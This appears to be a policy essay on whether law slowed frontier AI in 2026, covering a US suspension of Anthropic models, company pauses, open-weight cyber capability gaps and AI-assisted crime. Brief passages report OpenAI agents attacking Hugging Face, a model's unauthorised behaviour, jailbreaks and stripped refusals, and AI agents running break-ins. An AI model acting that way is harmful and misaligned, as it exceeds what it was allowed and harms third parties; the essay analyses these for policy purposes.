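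CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users. A briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

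The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, gives a more alarming account. Amazon had reportedly sent the administration a report on a jailbreak of Mythos 5 that threatened national security, and the White House worried that China might get access. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and outsiders can't judge who was right without seeing the evidence.

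In a notice reposted by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day. Ramzanali and Lenhart attribute the outcome to informal negotiations. They add that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and that this restriction also ended within weeks.

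Meyer and Sitaraman's criticism of "presidential regulation" fits the episode closely. Anthropic could not respond in detail because the letter did not set out a case against it. Other developers learned that they might lose their newest product over a jailbreak, but not how serious the jailbreak had to be. Because the dispute ended in private talks, neither Congress nor the public could tell whether Anthropic had fixed something, promised something or just persuaded officials that they were mistaken.

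Officials could reply that a threat to national security sometimes requires them to act first and explain later, perhaps on intelligence they can't publish. A statute can allow for that. For example, a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last more than twice as long as the June suspension, but only after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Two days before the directive, Axios reported Amodei's view that government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. After the directive, Anthropic repeated that it wanted government to have this power and to exercise it through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

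The June order shows that an American official can take a leading model off the market within hours. It is much weaker evidence that law has slowed development, because it restricted access without forbidding training. But Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access to the company's best models, which may have slowed their work for a few weeks.

### Delaying a release and delaying training

When a company delays a release, customers and criminals get the model later, but the company's staff may already be using it to build the next one. The delay might help them by freeing computing power that customers would otherwise have used. Halting GPT-6.1 Astra protected the public from a model whose unauthorised behaviour worried OpenAI's researchers, but OpenAI had already trained it.

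Lifland and colleagues define pacing in terms of when developers build AIs above a given level. Anthropic's postponed pretraining is the clearest case on the list under that definition, because a delay to training postpones the capability itself. Pretraining is the long first stage on which later training builds, so a late start probably delays the whole model unless the company makes up the time afterwards. Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one advanced model while it tested the model and strengthened monitoring. That delay may matter as much as a training pause if AI now does a large part of the research.

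The companies have kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол*. On November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The broad trend shows no sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and the best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. An earlier Epoch estimate, with data to December 2025, was about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had held back for part of the summer, scored 167 when it came out in September 2026.

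But pauses this short would hardly show in the index. It rises 14 points a year, so a complete two-week halt would hold it back by about half a point. Epoch has revised a single model's score by nearly that much between editions of its tables. Anthropic's six weeks would hold the company's score back by about 1.6 points if it made no progress during them, and the effect would appear only when its next model comes out. A steady trend also doesn't rule out an effect, because growth might have accelerated without the laws and pauses.

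METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed within a year. If the company stopped entirely for six weeks and worked at double speed for the other 46, it would still make as much progress in the year as in 92 weeks at the old speed. This gives some reason to think that a delay of that length would slow the company by much less than the acceleration had sped it up.

Amodei wrote in his September essay that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. OpenAI's two general training pauses add up to 25 days. Amodei defends six weeks as substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a good reason to call six weeks a sacrifice, but it is less clear that it gives safety researchers enough time.

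OpenAI's new monitoring may slow the company more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that checking its models' activity adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run them. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI could do about a sixth less of the monitored work for as long as the monitoring lasted, whereas a two-week pause takes up only 4 per cent of a year. The extra computing power varies widely between kinds of work, and OpenAI can buy more chips. Still, a law that required thorough monitoring might slow development more than one that ordered a short pause.

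### Data centres, Europe and competition law

Laws that have little to do with AI safety can also slow the race by limiting computing power. In the November elections, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Bills in Congress would make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need, or tie their tax benefits to efficiency.

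These measures came too late to affect the models of 2026, which developers trained in data centres that already existed. They could matter from about 2028, because a large data centre takes years to plan and build. A county that refuses one may only push it to another county or abroad. But if enough places refuse, companies will have to pay more for sites and wait longer for power, and this will not require regulators to understand the models. The restriction is also crude, because it treats a data centre that stores family photographs much like one that trains a frontier model, and it gives the owner no reason to train more safely.

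Federal law may speed up frontier development rather than slow it. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres and change the federal permitting process. If the changes make permits easier to get, data centres could be built faster.

European rules have sometimes delayed products in Europe. In 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot while Ireland's data-protection regulator sought more information, then released it there in July. A company generally trains a model once for the whole world, so it loses some sales when a European launch is late, but the model's development does not slow. The rules would slow development only if the lost revenue reduced what the company could spend on training, or if the company decided to meet European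 requirements before training the model.

Existing law may even stop companies from slowing down together. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He probably meant competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. If so, the two companies had more freedom to pause separately, each at the risk of falling behind, than to agree on a common pause that would have let both keep their positions.

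### What moved the companies

The timing suggests that accidents did more than laws to prompt the summer pauses. SB 53 took effect in January, and no training pause followed for half a year. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules. Neither company stopped training then, but OpenAI did within weeks of learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The EU's power to fine developers began on 2 August, close enough to the pause to make the cause less certain, but OpenAI's explanation cites the attack and Astra's abilities and doesn't mention European law.

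In another statement, OpenAI presents the August pause as carrying out its commitment to slow or stop when it can't make a system safe enough, though a company has reason to credit its own prudence. The law may have had some less visible influence. OpenAI's own safety framework required stronger safeguards for a model as capable as Astra, and SB 53 lets California sue a large developer that breaks its published framework. But OpenAI wrote the first version of that framework years before SB 53, and a maximum penalty of $1 million would hardly have determined when it released its most important product. The June directive against Anthropic probably worried OpenAI's managers more. Two months later, they had good reason to tell the White House about Astra before being asked.

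Anticipation of new laws explains Anthropic's November delay better than it explains the August pauses. In August, Republicans controlled Congress and Trump was dismissing calls for regulation. By the end of November, Democrats were preparing to take over both chambers, and Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders had joined calls for a bill. Amodei himself describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following the law he proposes, which the company hopes "to formalize over time".

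One of those measures is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new advanced model to improve future models, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days he would put into law. It would allow up to 26 rounds of improvement a year, compared with four to six under the longer wait. A company might start with such a small step because it sincerely wants everyone to slow down, but a bigger step would hurt it too much while its rivals carried on. It could also be trying to influence the coming law, or to look responsible while the law is drafted. Bullock favours this second explanation. According to Common Dreams, he wrote on social media that, judging by its lobbying, Anthropic wants to race towards recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible. If Congress passes nothing in 2027 and Anthropic lengthens the wait anyway, his explanation will look much weaker.

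A disclosure law such as California's SB 53 could slow a company indirectly, by exposing a danger that its customers or investors would not accept. Legislators did not write SB 53 to delay models, however, and most of what the public learned about the 2026 accidents came from voluntary statements, journalists and outside researchers.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had once promised more than a six-week delay. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how its safeguards should grow with its models, committed it to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in a new version in February 2026, arguing that the world might be less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it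 lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a serious argument that if the careful company stops and the careless ones don't, the careless ones will build the most capable models. But that argument applied just as well when Anthropic first promised to stop. Anthropic changed the promise when rivals were close and a pause would have been expensive, which is when a promise to stop is most useful.

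Anthropic then slowed down twice within ten months without having pledged to, which suggests that competition does not make restraint impossible. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the November delay. However, Anthropic chose the length of both slowdowns and set the conditions, which it could change. Fortune (2026) reported in September that safety experts welcomed the new controls and pauses at both companies, though some said more was needed.

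California law did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, so the duty to follow a published framework may never have applied to the older policy. Even if it had, SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. A law that required every frontier developer to pause under the same conditions would remove the reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping the pledge, at least with respect to its American competitors.

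## What open-weight release puts beyond enforcement

A regulator can control a model only through someone who already controls it. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can monitor for abuse, cut off customers, repair safeguards that someone has bypassed, and withdraw the model. Anthropic could obey the Commerce Department's June order within hours because it had this control. If it had published the weights a week earlier, it could still have shut down its own service, but everyone with a copy could have kept running the model.

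A July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes the loss of control over released weights as permanent because copies can spread to private machines that nobody monitors. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often remove those refusals. Some open models refuse few harmful requests to begin with. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

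Some enforcement remains possible after a model is published, because the largest models are hard to run. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the browser maker Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Most people who use such a model will probably rent it from a hosting company, which can keep records and ban customers much as the developer could. But governments would have to reach every host in every country, and a group with enough money can buy its own machines. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below, so the open-weight lag is longer for someone with one computer than for someone with a data centre.

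### How far open models trail

AISI gave GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 70 short tasks testing skills such as cryptography, finding vulnerabilities and breaking into websites. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

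AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. Based on both kinds of test, AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper at advertised prices. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so a user could make more than 40 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

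AISI lists several reasons for caution about its results. Nobody defended the simulated network, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI made little effort to maximize the open models' performance, so they may be slightly more capable than they appeared. It tested only hacking, so its figures can't be applied to biology. Only 8 of the 70 tasks were at the expert level, so there is the least evidence about the most dangerous skills. AISI also said it could not predict from these results whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

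A second test in July suggests they had not yet done so. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. They asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The leading American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The overall scores were 76.2 per cent for the leading American models, 32.2 for Kimi K3 and 24.4 for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

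On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and an attacker can run the model repeatedly, so for a small firm with weak defences that one success may matter more than the average. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability, whereas customers get versions with the safeguards on. Someone planning a break-in may find a weaker model that never refuses more useful than a stronger model with safeguards.

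Others have measured the lag since then. Epoch AI compared hacking ability, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Mozilla used METR's time horizons. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability and looked up, for each open model, when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

| Measurement | Ability tested | Open model | Lag |
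|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | nearly 7 months |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware, September | Length of task | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, reported by Mantell and Stewart, October | Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

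Part of the spread comes from different ways of counting. AISI compares release dates, while Epoch counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had been public for about two months. GLM-5.3's score falls between those of closed models from March and April, so it was four or five months behind when it was released in August, which is close to AISI's result. Epoch also cautions that some scores rest on only a few tests.

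Even allowing for this, hacking ability seems to reach open models more slowly than general ability does. The Decoder guesses that developers who train on closed models' answers pick up little about hacking because American companies block those answers. A legislator worried about cyberattacks should plan around a lag of four to seven months rather than the 64-day figure, which is for general ability.

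All these measurements start from the public release of a closed model, but Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A government that can inspect unreleased models would therefore have more warning than the table suggests.

### What the lag means for legislation

A court can fine the developer after publication, but the fine won't restore the lost controls. If the European Commission ordered the recall of an open model, the developer could comply by deleting its download page, but every existing copy would still work. To prevent anything, a law has to apply before release, for example by requiring tests, imposing a waiting period or letting an agency forbid publication.

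The duty also has to bind the developer in its own country, because foreign courts have little power over it. Most of the leading open models are Chinese. Even a Chinese developer that moved to San Francisco might escape California's SB 53 by falling below its computation threshold. As of 20 October, the Chinese models trained with the most computation had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold, according to Epoch estimates cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

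AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare for what the latest closed models can already do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI had given this network stronger protection and had not planted a way in. The newer model's median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

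The same report lists AISI's reservations. The models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. If open models follow with the usual lag, a comparable one will be free to download between January and April 2027. It may take longer, since nobody knows whether that lag will hold after such a large jump in capability.

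Few legislatures can pass a law before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. At the lag AISI measured for most of 2025, an ability that first appeared in a closed model on the day Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 would have been available in a downloadable model two to six months before the law applied. Even the EU's hurried Digital Omnibus took longer than the current lag. Only China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which took four months, would have been in time.

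A legislature that waits for a closed model to show a dangerous ability will therefore usually be too late to stop open models from acquiring it. It would have to create the power to hold back a model in advance and let an agency decide when to use it. The FRONTIER Act would do this for models above its threshold. If the Commerce Secretary held back an open model for the full length of a provisional and then a final order, defenders would gain 135 days, as long as nobody else published an equally capable model in the meantime. An order issued the day after publication would achieve almost nothing.

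### The case for openness

AISI measures the dangers of open-weight models and also describes their benefits. A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to the developer. Users can adapt the model to particular tasks and pay only for computing. The developer can't change or discontinue the version they rely on. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

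The June suspension made independence from vendors look more valuable, since a company running an open model on its own servers would not have been affected. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini give export controls as one reason their security firm, Hacktron, tests open models. They find hidden restrictions more annoying, since a closed model may stop working on security problems without anyone being able to tell why. Hacktron sells AI-based security testing, so it has an interest in models that don't refuse such work. But its complaint supports Uren's point that stricter refusals would hinder defenders too.

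Open models have already helped defenders. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used them to fight off OpenAI's agents in July. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that receive little attention.

Open-weight models also put pressure on prices. Mozilla reported that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a widely used index, at 60 per cent of the price. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used in August were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. According to the Linux Foundation, closed providers still took 96 per cent of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, so customers evidently pay for closed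 models when the work matters enough.

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI research, doubts that open release is as dangerous as many people fear. He argued in early October that if Mythos had become open-weight in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". In his view, GLM-5.3 had since reached the ability that made Mythos alarming, and little had changed more than a month after its release. He thought the predictions of disaster could be tested against events and were so far proving wrong.

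A wave of critical software vulnerabilities followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is "nervous about it", and is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs. He mentions that Epoch's staff used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. He adds that a real attacker would still have to get people to visit such a site, and that finding a flaw is only one of many steps.

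Lambert's evidence is weaker than he first thought, only partly because of the October vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's index and Mythos Preview scores 165, so the open model may not have reached the level he was discussing. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool. But a rise in disclosed vulnerabilities is ambiguous evidence of danger, because someone has to find and report a flaw before others can fix it.

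Most of the benefits of openness don't depend on getting the newest weights immediately. A researcher who studies how models work, or a hospital that wants to keep its records private, would lose little by waiting a few months. Companies that compete on price would lose more, since customers might not choose a model that always comes out half a year late. A delay for the few most capable models is easier to defend than a general ban, but it would mainly hurt the developers whose competition keeps prices down.

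### How Europe treats open models

European legislators tried to protect these benefits while keeping control of the most capable models. Article 53 of the AI Act exempts developers of open models from preparing technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on their models. To qualify, developers must publish the weights, along with information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

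The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model above its computation threshold has such risk. The largest Chinese models are at about twice that threshold, so they should have to meet the same duties as closed ones. Under Recital 97, offering a model as a direct download is one way of placing it on the European market. A Beijing developer that offers its weights to Europeans is therefore covered in principle, and the AI Office sent requests for information to Chinese companies in August.

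Some of the duties fit open models badly. A developer can test a model for systemic risks before publishing it, but afterwards it can't see how people use the copies, so it may learn of a serious incident from the news. The duty to protect a model from theft also loses most of its purpose once the developer has published the weights.

The Act leaves a further gap for people who alter an open model. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, they generally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Few people who adapt a downloaded model come close to that, so the threshold exempts most small businesses, along with most people who want to make a model more dangerous.

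### China's change of direction

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to a list of exports that the government bans or restricts. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, including the weights of the country's most capable models. According to ChinaTalk, a company would need an export licence for any model that used at least 10^26 operations in training, had at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), or ranked in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

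No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the computation threshold, and only four had passed two trillion parameters. Developers could deliberately keep their models below that parameter count. The top-ten condition is harder to avoid but very vague, since rankings differ and the draft doesn't specify whose ranking applies.

The draft would also ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI tools that help find vulnerabilities would need a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm briefing dated 20 November, still describes these controls as proposals, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October.

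The ministry says it wants to keep such tools from non-state actors and other malicious users, according to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state-run Global Times. Yet the draft would not cover technology that is already public, and open-source projects would get automatic licences once they registered. Making it hard to sell weights to one foreign company would do little to prevent misuse if it were still easy to give them to everybody. Officials would at least learn of a release through registration, while they could still object.

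The exemption for public technology also gives companies a reason to publish quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, well above the proposed limit. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, while the ministry was still collecting comments. Nothing shows that the deadline influenced Moonshot, but ChinaTalk had pointed out this incentive two weeks earlier.

Under China's proposed export controls, foreign users would keep access to Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). But installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export (The Straits Times, 2026, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*). These terms favour selling a service over releasing the weights, which would leave more control with the developer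 and with Beijing.

Chinese companies have already become more careful. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had launched the latest version of its flagship model, Qwen, without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August.

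Moonshot removed material related to hacking from the data and exercises it used to train K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, while a similar version trained without the reductions scored 90.5 per cent. The Indian Express notes that nobody has independently verified the results. If the score is a success rate, K3.1 Pro failed twice as often as the other version, but that would hardly stop someone who can try again. K3.1 Pro also remained better at hacking than Kimi K3.

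Leaving material out of training should last longer than teaching a model to refuse, because the model has less ability for anyone to unlock. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, calls the method a good balance between cost and effectiveness but says no method can eliminate the risk. Moonshot's promise would still allow it to publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed one, because the company aims only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

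The dates fit poorly with the idea that export rules changed the companies' behaviour. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft appeared, but it had to choose the model's training data before training it, so it must have made that decision before the draft. Z.ai's security review came two months before the draft. Officials may have told the companies privately what was coming, or the companies may have shared the officials' worries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' hacking abilities would become strong enough to do real harm.

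The episode is good evidence that developers can restrain a model before release and that a small number of companies make the important decisions, but much weaker evidence that law made them do so. Alibaba's choice matters most because withholding the weights keeps every means of control in place. But Alibaba sells access to its models, and free copies would compete with that business. If it continues to withhold weights after China starts granting automatic licences, commercial reasons will look like a better explanation than law.

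Raschka's figures give a rough idea of what a strict Chinese rule could achieve. On 3 December the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind the closed frontier in general ability, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. With only American open models available, the lag would have been almost twice as long. An American ban on open weights would not have changed the lag that day.

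## What the law can do about criminal groups

Many criminals use the same commercial AI services as everyone else, sometimes through stolen accounts, so they have not had to wait for open-weight models to catch up with the frontier. What they do with these services is already illegal almost everywhere. The hard part is finding them and, if they live abroad, getting them into court.

### How much criminals use AI

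People who sell AI tools to criminals and companies that sell protection against those tools both want them to look powerful. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reported an 89 per cent rise in AI-enabled attacks in 2025, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much AI contributed to each attack. IBM found that AI played a part in one in four malicious data breaches across 602 organisations, which could include anything from a chatbot polishing a phishing email to an agent running a whole break-in.

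*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) concludes that criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity. The study covers 163 discussions on 21 cybercrime forums between January and July 2025. The most common subject was the misuse of commercial AI products, especially how to get round their safeguards. Of the 61 discussions about legally available tools, 32 mentioned ChatGPT, 17 DeepSeek and 12 Claude. Participants liked open models because nobody monitors them, but complained that they were weaker and ran slowly on home computers. Many thought AI was more useful for fraud than for writing malicious software.

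They also give reasons to be careful with that conclusion. The most skilled criminals may keep their best methods to themselves, and some of the people posting were probably undercover security analysts. The data also end in July 2025, which is old for this subject.

The forums carried many advertisements for AI built for crime, under names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 such products, but only six came up more than twice, and experienced users dismissed many of them as scams. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that most of these services still had no model of their own. They typically rely on jailbreaks, altered open-weight models or "wrappers", thin programs that pass a customer's request to somebody else's model. The original WormGPT closed in August 2023. Later products sold under the name share none of its code and often just forward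 requests to commercial models such as Grok. An advertisement for a criminal AI is therefore poor evidence of a new ability. The reliance on mainstream models may also help investigators, because a provider can cut off a wrapper that depends on its model.

Investigations of actual break-ins are better evidence of harm. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* describes several cases from mid-2026, including JadePuffer, an attack in which a single hacker had AI agents write the exploit code, steal data and negotiate with the victim. A researcher at another security firm pointed out that the AI may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that it encrypted the victim's data in a way no one could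 reverse, so the victim had little to gain by paying.

A South Korean case is better established because police have arrested the suspects and recovered the stolen data. Seven people allegedly took 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations, including hospitals and universities, and police suspect that they used AI on 60 of these targets, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). They demanded a total of $272,000 from 38 victims, or about $7,200 each. A gang working entirely by hand might not have bothered with such small sums. But the gang had already been active since September 2025 when its alleged leader reportedly began to rely heavily on AI in August 2026, which greatly increased the scale of the operation.

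In the most widely reported finding of the autumn, CrowdStrike said in October that a group it calls Vapor Panda had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, using AI agents that ran mostly on DeepSeek's model. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). CrowdStrike links the group to China and regards its purpose as espionage, so the campaign is poor evidence about ordinary gangs.

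But gangs use the same software. Vapor Panda used ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides a break-in into tasks for several agents. Google's threat researchers have seen extortion gangs use it since late August, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The attackers still relied on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and ARTEX is crude enough that it leaves its own name in files on the victim's machines. Rohit Nambiar, one of the Google researchers, said he had seen no evidence yet of hacking without a human in charge. So far AI seems to have changed how many victims a criminal can attack, and how fast, much more than it has changed the methods.

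### Old offences

Frontier AI laws such as SB 53 impose duties on developers, and extending those duties to gangs would achieve very little. A penalty for failing to publish a safety framework will not deter someone who already risks prison for extortion.

The laws that do apply are much older. Computer-crime statutes forbid people to enter a system without permission, whatever tool they use, and laws against fraud and extortion also apply whatever technology is used. The pacing problem therefore hardly affects these offences. South Korean police charged the seven suspects with extortion and with violating the country's law on information networks.

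The law is less clear about people who write the tools. The Chinese engineer who published ARTEX said it was for learning and local testing and should not be used against live systems. Under the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe cybercrime treaty opened in 2001, countries agree to punish people who make or distribute hacking tools intending them to be used for crime. The convention protects authorised security testing. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove what the engineer intended, which is difficult because honest testers want the same program.

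### Where a cross-border case stalls

In late September 2026, an attacker began breaking into South Korean financial companies. By 5 October, seven had reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The attacker avoided the banks' core networks and attacked easier targets, such as systems used by contractors and loan agents.

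Police opened a formal case on 6 October, about a week after the attack on Shinhan Bank, and assigned 28 investigators to it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police open formal AI bank hack probe* reports that officials had by then traced the attacks to 19 internet addresses in 12 countries. Two days later they had 28 addresses, but most were relays that hid the attacker's real location. Traces of ARTEX on one server led some people to blame China, although anyone can download the program.

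CrowdStrike got further because the attacker had been careless. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that a server in Hong Kong held unprotected folders with records of the attacker's sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In one session the user asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Maoming, a city in Guangdong province. But The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) notes that the user had first entered a date of birth that would make the person 19. A man who answered a phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter, according to CNA's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks*. The CV is a good lead, but its details could be invented or belong to somebody else.

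To turn the lead into evidence, police need records that connect an account to a person, such as a payment or a login from a home connection. *Police working with FBI to trace hackers behind recent cyberattacks* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports, citing sources, that Korean police had begun asking American AI and security companies for account details and access logs through the FBI. But the attacker mainly used a DeepSeek model. The most useful records are probably in China if the attacker used DeepSeek's own service, and there may be no records at all if the attacker ran a copy of the model on a private or rented machine.

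Even if the police identify a man in Guangdong, Chinese law forbids the extradition of Chinese citizens. South Korea could only ask China to prosecute him, and Chinese officials would have to be willing to accept the evidence. On 26 October, Seoul police described the arrests of the seven domestic suspects as South Korea's first in a large-scale AI hacking case, so they had evidently arrested nobody for the bank attacks by then.

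Other recent South Korean cases suggest that a suspect's location matters more than the technology.

| Case | Where the suspects were | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from about 90 organisations, partly with AI | South Korea | Seven arrests | 4 months from the first complaint |
| Theft from bank and cryptocurrency accounts | Thailand | Alleged leader extradited | 12 months from the request for his arrest |
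| Malware that redirected cryptocurrency payments | Lithuania, then Georgia | Suspect extradited | 5 years and 4 months from the start of the investigation |
| Bank attacks of autumn 2026 | Possibly China | No arrest by 26 October | Still open |

The alleged leader in the Thai case is a Chinese citizen, and South Korea was able to extradite him because he was working from Bangkok. It sent prosecutors to Thailand and held regular video conferences with their Thai counterparts, according to The Korea Herald's *Chinese hacker ringleader extradited over W38b theft targeting BTS' Jungkook, others*. In the malware case, investigators searched the suspect's home in Lithuania in December 2024, but police arrested him only when he travelled to Georgia the following April. A criminal who stays in a country that refuses to extradite him can avoid trial indefinitely.

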